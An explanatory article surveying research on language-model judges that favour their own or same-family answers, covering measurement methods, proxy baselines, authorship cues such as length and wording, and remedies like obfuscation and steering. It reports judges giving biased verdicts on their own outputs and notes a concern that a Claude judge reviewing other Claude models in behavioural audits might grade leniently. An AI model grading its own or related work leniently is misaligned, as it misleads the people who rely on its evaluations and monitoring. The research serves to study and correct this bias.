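# Suppressing self-recognition in language-model judges by removing authorship cues

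## Why a language-model judge may favour its own text

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to evaluate text, usually text written by other language models. The judge reads a question with one or more answers, then scores the answers or picks the better one. Developers rely on such judges because human readers are slow and expensive. Since 2023, however, researchers have suspected that judges rate their own writing more highly than it deserves. One explanation is that a judge can recognise its own writing. Several research groups have tried to reduce this bias by disguising the answers before the judge reads them, altering the judge's internal activity, or retraining it.

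*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the use of a language model to evaluate answers "LLM-as-a-judge" and describes its basic formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. A researcher can add a reference solution for the judge to check against, which helps with mathematics. The paper supports the method with the finding that GPT-4, a model by OpenAI, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

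Developers use judges most visibly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. When a question has no single right answer, the judge's choices decide the ranking. Developers also use judges to select training data and to support decisions about models still in development, according to *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026).

A judge can also supply the reward in training, the score used to determine which outputs to make more likely. A biased score arguably does more damage there than on a leaderboard, since the new model learns from it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, warned that a reward model may give higher scores to models that resemble it, and that the bias may grow if a model trains on its own feedback.

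Language-model judges are also used for monitoring. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it often asks its Claude models to review transcripts of other models' behaviour. Its automated behavioural audits depend on these reviews. It also warned that a Claude judge that recognises the model under review as itself, or as another Claude model, might grade it more leniently, whether "intentionally or accidentally".

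### One comparison, step by step

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about long passages, with correct answers from human annotators. In a made-up example of this format, the passage is a story about a lighthouse keeper who hides a letter from his daughter, and the question is why. Model A picks option 2, that the letter would make her leave the island, and adds, "Her restlessness in the opening scene underscores this." Model B picks option 3, that the letter reveals a debt, and notes that the keeper goes to the bank the same morning. The annotators' correct answer is option 3.

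A researcher gives a judge the story, the question and both answers, labelled "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" with no model names, and asks which answer is better. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second), so the researcher asks again with the order reversed. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer both times. Mahbub and Feng discarded every pair for which the verdict changed with the order.

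Suppose next that the judge is Model A, which now compares its own answer with a competitor's. The answer is its own only in a limited sense. Mahbub and Feng note that the model gets a different prompt in each role and does not behave exactly the same way in both. The set-up also gives it no memory of having written Answer 1. Panickssery and colleagues therefore use "self" only in the empirical sense that the same underlying model produced the text and now evaluates it. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

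Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own text or score it higher. Self-recognition is its ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues measured them by showing a model the same pair of news summaries in two separate prompts, asking in one which summary it preferred and in the other which it had written. A model can in principle prefer its own text without recognising it, or recognise it without preferring it.

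A judge may also favour text from other models in its family, meaning models from the same developer or lineage, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. If a small Llama model judged the lighthouse answers and leaned towards the one by a larger Llama model, that would be family favouritism. Awuni and colleagues separated this from self-preference by never showing a judge its own output. Other papers do not always separate the two so clearly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for the judge's own outputs and for its family's side by side. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions an even wider definition, in which self-preference covers any output similar to the judge's own.

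### When a judge is right to choose itself

When Model A judges its own answer against Model B's, it may choose its own although the answer key favours Model B's. This is harmful self-preference, which *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls illegitimate self-preference. If the key favours Model A's answer, the same choice is correct and is called legitimate self-preference. If the key favours Model B's answer and Model A chooses it, the result is called unbiased agreement.

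| | Judge's own answer is better | Other model's answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | legitimate self-preference | harmful self-preference |
| Judge picks the other answer | error against itself | unbiased agreement |

The scheme of Barzdukas and colleagues does not include the case in the bottom-left cell, but that case does occur. Mahbub and Feng found that the weaker models they tested often preferred another model's reasoning when their own answer was right.

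The share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of bias, because a model that always writes the better answer should always pick its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier work for failing to separate self-preference from answer quality. The measure can also miss bias when a judge rarely picks its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but the Qwen judge still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

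Making this distinction requires a standard of quality independent of the judge. For reading-comprehension questions, the annotators' answer key is enough. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the result. News summaries have no answer key, so Barzdukas and colleagues used the majority vote of several uninvolved models, which they call gold judges, and checked 283 of those decisions by hand. "Harmful" in their results therefore means that the judge disagreed with a panel of other models, which is a weaker claim than that it was wrong.

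### The self-recognition hypothesis

Researchers have suspected that language-model judges favour their own text for about as long as they have used such judges. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for this possibility, and compared the win rates that model judges gave to each model with those that humans gave. Some judges seemed to favour themselves, but they also favoured certain other models. Because the differences were small and the data limited, the study could not determine whether the bias existed. Zheng and colleagues noted that a controlled test would be hard because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Any attempt to disguise an answer's author still faces the same difficulty.

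Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether a model that gives its own text a higher score does so because it recognises the text, or whether the match between author and judge is a coincidence. They proposed the self-recognition hypothesis, which holds that the judge can tell which text is its own and that this biases its verdict. Among other evidence, they reported that as training made models better at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew. Mahbub and Feng state the hypothesis more cautiously, describing self-recognition as a partial cause of the preference.

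The hypothesis can hold for Model A only if something indicates to it that it wrote Answer 1. An authorship cue is anything in the prompt or the candidate that helps the judge tell who wrote the candidate. The plainest cue is a label, which some experiments add deliberately. In one version of their test, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the two summaries "your response" and "other model's response" in the prompt. Without a label, the judge has only the text to go on. Model A might write "underscores" where most writers would write "shows", and that one word may be enough to raise the odds that it recognises its own answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats labels and recognition from the text as broadly alike in effect, on the view that what matters is whether the judge believes it wrote a text. The paper also cautions that an explicit label differs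 from recognition by reading, and that how judges represent authorship internally remains an open question.

Panickssery and colleagues distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. On the capability reading, models that are better at recognising their own text show stronger self-preference overall. On the example reading, a judge prefers a particular answer because it recognises that answer as its own. Their experiments address the capability reading, and they suggested testing the example reading by altering or paraphrasing texts to block recognition. Disguising an answer can therefore serve both as a remedy for self-preference and as a test of the example reading.

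A judge may also favour its own text for reasons other than recognition. It finds its own text easy to predict, and it might reward predictable text without registering who wrote it. Model A may also be repeating a mistake, since it misread the story when it answered the question and may misread it again when it judges. In that case it would choose option 2 whoever had defended it, and disguising the text would not help.

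### Where one can intervene

A researcher can intervene at three points when a judge compares two answers: the text it reads, its activations while it reads, and its weights.

The simplest method is to change the text. The researcher can strip out a name label, or replace "underscores" in Answer 1 with "shows", and then run the comparison as before. This requires no access to the judge's internals, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can only prompt. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that such "authorship obfuscation" become standard practice if self-preference proved as widespread as position bias. An edit may make the answer worse, however. The judge would then choose it less often because of its lower quality, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the edit had reduced self-preference.

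Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. Each layer produces a long list of them, which the next layer uses as input. A researcher who has the model on their own machine can push its behaviour in one direction by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at some layer each time the model runs. This leaves the candidate texts and the model itself unchanged, so the judge behaves as it did before once the vector is removed. Barzdukas and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by Meta with openly available weights.

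A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it computes its activations from any text. Further training changes them permanently. Researchers can show the judge many comparisons with the verdict it should have given, and adjust the weights until it gives that verdict more often. Barzdukas and colleagues did this to compare it with steering. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of wanted and unwanted replies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried two of the three points, namely the style of the responses and the data for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

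These interventions do not test the self-recognition hypothesis equally well. Editing the text targets the authorship cues. If Model A can no longer identify its own answer after the edit but still prefers it, recognition did not drive the choice. A steering vector can reduce the bias without testing whether recognition causes it. One of the two methods in *Breaking the Mirror* computes the vector as the difference between the average activations for biased and unbiased verdicts, so it points away from the bias whatever its cause. Training on corrected verdicts could likewise reduce the bias without showing why the judge favoured its own answer.

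### Repaired verdicts and spoiled ones

None of these remedies uses the correct answers, so each acts on good verdicts as well as bad ones. Researchers add a steering vector to every comparison, including those in which the judge was right to choose its own answer, and a word-swapping rule likewise changes every answer the judge wrote.

Eliminating harmful self-preference can make a judge less accurate overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Model A judges 100 pairs, and its own answer is better in 60 of them. It chooses itself in all 60, and also in 20 of the 40 pairs where the other answer is better, so 80 verdicts are correct and 20 show harmful self-preference. A remedy that makes the judge always pick the other answer eliminates all 20 harmful verdicts but also overturns the 60 legitimate ones, leaving only 40 correct verdicts. A milder remedy that corrects 10 of the harmful verdicts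 and spoils 4 of the correct ones raises the total from 80 to 86.

In this example, correct verdicts outnumber biased ones by four to one, so a remedy that makes 10% of the correct verdicts wrong must fix 40% of the biased ones just to keep overall accuracy the same. The ratio may well be similar for strong judges, because Chen and colleagues found that the self-preference of capable models is mostly legitimate.

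Barzdukas and colleagues score a remedy on effectiveness, the fraction of biased verdicts it corrects, and stability, the fraction of correct verdicts it preserves. They also report legitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement separately, because the two can fail in different ways. A remedy that pushes the judge away from its own text will mostly damage legitimate self-preference. Damage to unbiased agreement is stranger, because it means the remedy made the judge switch from the other model's answer, which it had correctly chosen, to its own worse one.

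## Measuring favouritism and telling it from error

The way researchers measure self-preference affects whether a remedy appears to work, and can make the same judge look strongly biased or not biased at all. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer. Researchers have since added controls for the order and quality of the candidate answers and, most recently, for mistakes the judge would make no matter who wrote the answers.

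### Swapping the candidates

Researchers who ask about each pair in both orders must combine two verdicts that may conflict. Mahbub and Feng discarded the conflicting pairs. Chen and colleagues kept them, and also allowed the judge to declare a tie. If the judge picked an answer in one order and declared a tie in the other, they counted the pick, and if it picked a different answer each time, they recorded a tie. *Beyond the Surface* uses probabilities instead. The judge has to reply with "A" or "B", and the researcher averages the probability of each answer's letter over the two orders. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and that answer wins.

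These choices matter because conflicts are common. *Beyond the Surface* also tested three commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, and each gave conflicting verdicts on more than 45% of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of pairs and the other model's answer on 1.8%. Excluding the conflicting pairs puts its rate of choosing itself at 96.6%, above the 88.0% rate at which the gold judges chose it, while including them puts it at 51.8%, far below the gold judges' rate. *Beyond the Surface* says only that the model "may" show self-preference.

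Discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts also changes the sample. A judge's verdicts presumably conflict most often on pairs it can hardly tell apart, so the remaining pairs are mostly ones where it had a strong preference.

### Comparing verdicts with known answers

The raw rate at which a judge picks its own answer depends on its opponents as well as its skill, since any model wins more often against weak ones. Chen and colleagues therefore gave all their judges the same seven opponents, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The eleven judges were Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming exercises). On all three, the judges that solved more of the tasks also picked themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82,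 as one would expect even if the judges were fair.

To separate favouritism from error, Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When both are correct, the judge can only choose on style, and when both are wrong, there is no right verdict. They then computed two rates. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. The legitimate self-preference ratio is how often the judge's own answer is correct when the judge picks it.

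A judge can score high both on the share of its self-choices that are correct and on how often it chooses itself when its own answer is wrong, because the first rate is measured over all its self-choices and the second only over the pairs where its answer is wrong. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of itself were correct, yet when its own answer was wrong it still chose it 86% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and that it chooses itself in all 96. If it also chooses its own wrong answer in three or four of the remaining four pairs, almost all its self-choices are correct, although it hardly ever chooses the other answer when it should.

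The harmful rate tended to rise with the model's skill, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, because strong models make fewer mistakes but stand by them more often. Another possible explanation is that the problems a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, and a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, as when Model A misreads the lighthouse story twice. Checking a verdict against the answer key can show that it was wrong, but not that authorship influenced it.

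### The DBG score

For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* relies on gold judges. Its score rests on a simple model of judging. Each answer has a true quality, and the judge's score for an answer is that quality plus a bias. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The probability that the judge picks itself is then σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an unbiased judge it would be σ(δ). The DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average gap over all questions:

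DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Favouritism is measured as the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answers minus the share in which the gold judges pick those answers. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The test used 500 questions each from AlpacaEval (open-ended requests to an assistant), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of German–English translations.

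The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. By the gold judges' standard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers by 2.2 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Without the gold judgments, the Qwen model would appear to mildly favour itself, because the Llama model gave the Qwen answers a win rate of 50.0% on the same pairs.

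Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models and gave the larger model a win rate of 63%, close to the gold judges' 66%. But the annotators and the gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, so they have fairly little effect on the DBG score. They matter more when a researcher uses the gold verdict to label each choice as harmful or legitimate.

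Using the DBG score, *Beyond the Surface* found much less self-preference in larger models. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. The paper suggests that larger models are better at following instructions and at judging. But the formula counts any departure from the gold verdicts as self-preference, with no term for a judge's ordinary mistakes, so the score can reflect poor judging as well as bias.

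### Splitting the bias into two parts

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes essentially the same difference and splits it up. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one, according to an answer key or gold judges. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability with which the judge votes for itself when its own answer is worse. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the same average for the pairs in which its own answer is better. Overall, then, the judge votes for itself at a rate of Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. A perfect judge would do so at the rate Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives

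bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The paper calls the first term unearned credit and the other unrecognised merit.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, so Acc is 0.60. The judge votes for itself with probability 0.85 when its answer is better and 0.45 when it is not. Unearned credit is then 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 and unrecognised merit is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. The bias is the difference, 0.09, which is also the gap between the 69% of votes the judge gives itself and the 60% it deserves. This bias looks modest because unrecognised merit cancels half of the unearned credit, so the paper concentrates on ILSP, the harmful rate.

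(LSP is not the legitimate ratio of Chen and colleagues. That ratio would be 0.51 / 0.69, or 74%, for this judge, because it measures how many of the judge's votes for itself are deserved.)

The formula can also show bias in a judge that picks at random. Such a judge has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. It will appear to favour itself by 42 points if its answers should win 8% of the time, and to disfavour itself by 10 points if they should win 60% of the time. The smallest Qwen model's DBG score of 41.7 is about what random judging would produce for a model that rarely writes the better answer.

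### The proxy baseline

The harmful rate alone does not solve the problem, because the coin-flipping judge still has a harmful rate of 50%. One also has to know how often the judge would have voted for an equally bad answer by someone else, which *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* measures directly. In the lighthouse example, the procedure works as follows.

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer lost. Model A chose option 2, and Model B's answer, option 3, was correct.
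2. Find other models that also lost to Model B on this question. Suppose Model C also gave a wrong answer. Its answer is the proxy.
3. Have Model A compare its own answer with Model B's, in both orders, and record the average probability of a vote for its own.
4. Have Model A compare Model C's answer with the same answer by Model B, again in both orders. Where there are several proxies, average over them.
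5. Subtract the probability of a vote for the proxy from the probability of a vote for Model A's own answer.

The average of these differences over all such questions is the excess, the part of the harmful rate that depends on the answer being the judge's own. A paired t-test checks whether the excess is above zero by more than chance would explain. If Model A had only misread the story, it should vote for Model C's wrong answer about as readily as for its own, and the excess should be near zero.

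Suppose the judge in the worked example, which voted for its own worse answers at a rate of 0.45, votes for proxies at a rate of 0.40. Its own answer is worse in 40% of comparisons, so the excess of 0.05 comes to 0.02 over all comparisons. The remaining 0.16 of the 0.18 in unearned credit would have gone to a bad answer from any source.

An excess of votes for its own answers does not prove that a judge recognises them. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would vote for its own more often than for a shorter proxy, even without recognising them.

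### Results on 37,448 pairs

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the experiments of four earlier papers on nine datasets, with this control added. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, except Llama-4-Scout, which is from 2025. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The proxy rates follow from the other two columns by subtraction.

| Task | Judge | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for proxy | Excess |
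|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| QuALITY | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| QuALITY | Llama-4-Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| News summaries (XSum) | GPT-4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

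Mahbub and Feng tried synonym replacement on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B voted for their own wrong answers about a third of the time, but they voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. On this evidence, only Llama-4-Scout favoured itself, and these two models had no favouritism for a disguise to remove.

On MMLU, by contrast, much of the bias remained. Seven of the eleven judges had a statistically significant excess, and among the Qwen2.5 models the excess grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. On MATH500, only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant excess. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B rests on just 20 examples, because it rarely failed a problem that another model solved.

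The control also changes which judges look most biased. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent, the harmful rate of the Qwen2.5 models falls with size while the excess tends to rise:

| Qwen2.5 model size (parameters) | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8 | 3.3 |
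| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model voted for worse answers about 50% of the time, as expected by chance, whether the answers were its own or another model's. Its high DBG score therefore seems to reflect an inability to judge. The larger models judged much better, but nearly half of the 32-billion-parameter model's remaining harmful rate was specific to its own answers. Recommending a larger judge to avoid self-preference confuses favouritism with error, because a larger judge may well give more correct verdicts overall and still favour itself more.

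*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is described inconsistently on its main figure, 89.6%. According to the abstract, 51% of the examples remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survived. The body says that the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. A lay summary on the conference's page for the paper says that the mark of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

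The tables support the version in the body. Dividing the rate of votes for proxies by the rate of votes for the judge's own worse answers gives a ratio for each combination of judge and task. The plain average of these ratios is 89.6% without the four news-summary results and about 93.5% with them. Both averages are loose summaries because ratios above 100%, from judges that voted for proxies more than for themselves, offset those from judges with a real excess of votes for themselves.

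Other numbers in the text differ from the tables. The share of experiments at or below zero is 44% in the text but 39% (21 of 54) in the main table. For MATH500, five of eleven judges are at or below zero in the text and seven in the table. Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval drops from 49% to 3.2% in the text and from 39.1% to 6.8% in the table. The share of results that stay significant, 28 of 54, closely matches the abstract. None of these discrepancies changes the general finding that about half of the earlier results are indistinguishable from ordinary error.

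### Are the proxies equally bad?

The method assumes that the proxy is about as bad as the judge's own answer, but the selection only guarantees that both lost to the same opponent, so one could be nearly right and the other nonsense. If the proxies are better than the judge's own answers, a fair judge will vote for them more often, and the subtraction will hide real self-preference.

On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judges in the original study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, voted for proxies about 18 to 23 points more often than for their own losing summaries. GPT-4's proxies came from Llama-3.1-405B, Hermes-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, all more than a year newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 may have disfavoured its own work, but it is at least as plausible that the newer models' summaries lost by a smaller margin.

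*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* replies that a much stronger model supplies few proxies because it seldom fails on the same questions as the judge. It also reports that, across judges and datasets, the judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its proxies. If a judge favours models from its own family, using them as proxies could hide its self-preference, but leaving them out barely changed the average excess.

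The most direct reply is to choose the proxies more strictly. In one version, the paper kept only proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that the two differed only in their reasoning. In another, it kept only proxies from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. It reports that the results had the same direction, except that the effect changed sign for two judges. Its table shows a sign change for four of the eleven judges, though all four had small effects under at least one choice of proxies.

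Under the stricter rules, the evidence for self-preference in large models is weaker but does not disappear. When the proxies had similar accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B's excess, averaged over the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks, fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, which is no larger than its standard error. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9, about twice its standard error, and stayed near 7.9 with proxies that had made the same mistake. Qwen2.5-72B is therefore the best-supported case of a judge that favours its own wrong answers.

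Even this check needs some caution. In the main results, Gemma-2-27B has a small positive excess on all three tasks, but its average in the table for the check is −6.8 points with the same kind of proxies. A weighted average of three positive numbers cannot be negative, so the two tables must differ in their data or settings.

The paper also measures how undecided the judges were, using entropy, which is highest when the two votes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. On questions the judge had got wrong, its average entropy was much the same for its own answer as for a proxy. The paper presents this as further evidence of ordinary uncertainty. This evidence is weak because entropy doesn't depend on which vote is more likely. A judge that votes for itself with probability 0.7 and for a proxy with probability 0.3 has the same entropy in both cases.

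### Reasoning before the verdict

Researchers can also use the proxy baseline to test remedies. Chen and colleagues compared judges that answered at once, the same judges writing out their reasoning before the verdict (chain-of-thought), and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. On MATH500 and MMLU, reasoning lowered the rate of harmful self-preference for every judge, and the long reasoners had the lowest rates. This makes sense if harmful self-preference is often just a mistake, since a judge that works through the problem again has a chance to notice the error.

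*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the step-by-step version, but not the long-reasoning one, on five judges and three tasks. The improvement was no longer uniform, as the harmful rate was lower than with immediate verdicts in only seven of the fifteen judge-task combinations. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B's excess over proxies rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's roughly doubled to 18.9.

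The paper describes the findings as inconsistent and points to a rise in self-preference on MMLU, but its tables are more favourable to reasoning as a remedy. On MMLU the harmful rate rose for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five, and over all tasks it was lower in eleven of fifteen combinations. However, the samples differ a good deal. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, there were 145 examples without reasoning and 887 with it. Reasoning may reduce the part of the bias that is specific to the judge's own answers, at least on some tasks, but these results cannot establish by how much.

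### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for pairs in which neither answer is better, rather than cases in which the judge's answer is worse. When the two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to favour its own.

Yang and colleagues had twenty models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. If the average scores of two answers to the same question differed by no more than 0.25, the pair counted as equal in quality. This threshold is narrow, given that the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average. To check the quality labels, the researchers had three experts group 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality. The experts' groups agreed with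 the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

Each model then judged its own answers against answers of equal quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a choice of its own answer only if the judge made it both times. For the baseline, the same judge compared equally good answers from two other models. The researchers designated one of these models as the target and counted how often the judge chose its answer both times. The bias score is the rate at which the judge chose its own answers minus the baseline rate.

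The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, probably does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they say it does. Every baseline pair is counted twice, once with each answer as the target, so a preference for long answers helps the target as often as it hurts it. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped. This usefully corrects for sensitivity to order. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, consistently chose its own answers in only 0.7% of pairs, but its baseline was also 0.7%. However, a judge that both prefers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The proxy baseline has the same weakness.

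Of the twenty judges, eight favoured their own answers by a statistically significant margin and nine disfavoured them. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at 0.307. It consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −0.229. Scores could differ widely between versions of one developer's model, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.226 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 at 0.024. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the gap was at least 2.5 points. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time, but six of these had a bias above 0.08, so a competent judge could still be biased, as with the larger Qwen models.

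Yang and colleagues try to reduce the bias with a prompt that makes the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before it reaches a verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may improve a judge's overall impression of an answer but has less influence on a narrow question, such as which answer is more accurate. On four judges with high scores, LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, the prompt reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting sometimes raised the bias slightly.

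Most of the average reduction comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three judges' bias must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper computed its mean. Gemma-3-12B had also missed the paper's threshold for a competent judge, with 78% correct. It is also unclear what the judges did, because the text describes a majority vote over the five comparisons, whereas the printed prompt tells the judge to consider the five points silently and reply with a single letter for overall quality.

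Whatever the mechanism, the prompt makes the judge favour its own answer less, even though the judge sees that answer with every authorship cue in place. A fall in measured self-preference after an answer is disguised therefore does not by itself show that the disguise worked by preventing recognition.

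## What gives the author away, and whether recognition causes the favouritism

To disguise an answer, a researcher has to know which of its features point to its author. Without name labels, a judge can still use the answer's wording, layout and length, how easy the text is to predict, how good it seems, and whether it agrees with the judge's own view of the question. Several of these features can also make a judge like an answer even when they reveal nothing about its author. This overlap is the main reason it has been hard to show that recognition causes self-preference.

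### Wording, format and length

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could recognise themselves through security questions, like those banks use to identify customers. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would reveal whether another copy of the same model had replied. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told the purpose. After discarding any answer that named a model or its developer, the researchers showed each model two, three or five answers, including its own, and asked it to pick out the one it had written.

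Models tended to recognise their own answers when those answers opened in a habitual way. Llama 3 70B's answers often open with a compliment to the user or excitement about the request. Claude 3 Opus's often open with a half-refusal, a statement that an AI system cannot help with the request, followed by help. Among answers of up to 100 words, Opus identified its own 82% of the time if they had a preamble, 75% if they had a refusal and 62% if they had neither. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 80%, 88% and 67%. GPT-3.5 scored about 40% in all three cases, so not every model can use such openings. Opus and Llama 3 70B also did better than chance on answers with neither opening, so cutting the openings would not have completely hidden who wrote the answers.

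Length can also give an author away. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested a small Llama model on summaries and continuations of existing texts. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the study that proposed the self-recognition hypothesis.) In three of four datasets, the model could distinguish its own text from other models' text, but it was using length as a cue, since its own text was often longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of this ability, although it could still distinguish its own text from human writing.

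Ackerman and Panickssery hesitate to dismiss length as a mere confound. They also tested the base model, which has not gone through post-training. Its guesses also depended on length, but in the wrong direction, attributing the longer text to someone else. The post-trained model may therefore have learned that it writes at length, in which case length is a true sign of authorship. But length also makes it harder to tell whether recognition causes a judge's favouritism, because many judges may favour long answers whoever wrote them.

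### How predictable the text is to the judge

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. In the lighthouse example, after "The keeper hid the", Model A might give "letter" a probability of 0.90, and "key" and "lamp" 0.05 each. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so "letter" would have a surprise of about 0.1 and "key" about 3.0.

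Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text turned out to be. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, and a perplexity of 4 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices between four equally likely tokens. Entropy is the surprise that the model should expect on average before it sees the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy for Model A's three options is 0.90 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 3.0, or about 0.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the model had given four words equal probability, the entropy would have been 1.39. Entropy depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, while perplexity also depends on which words actually came. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

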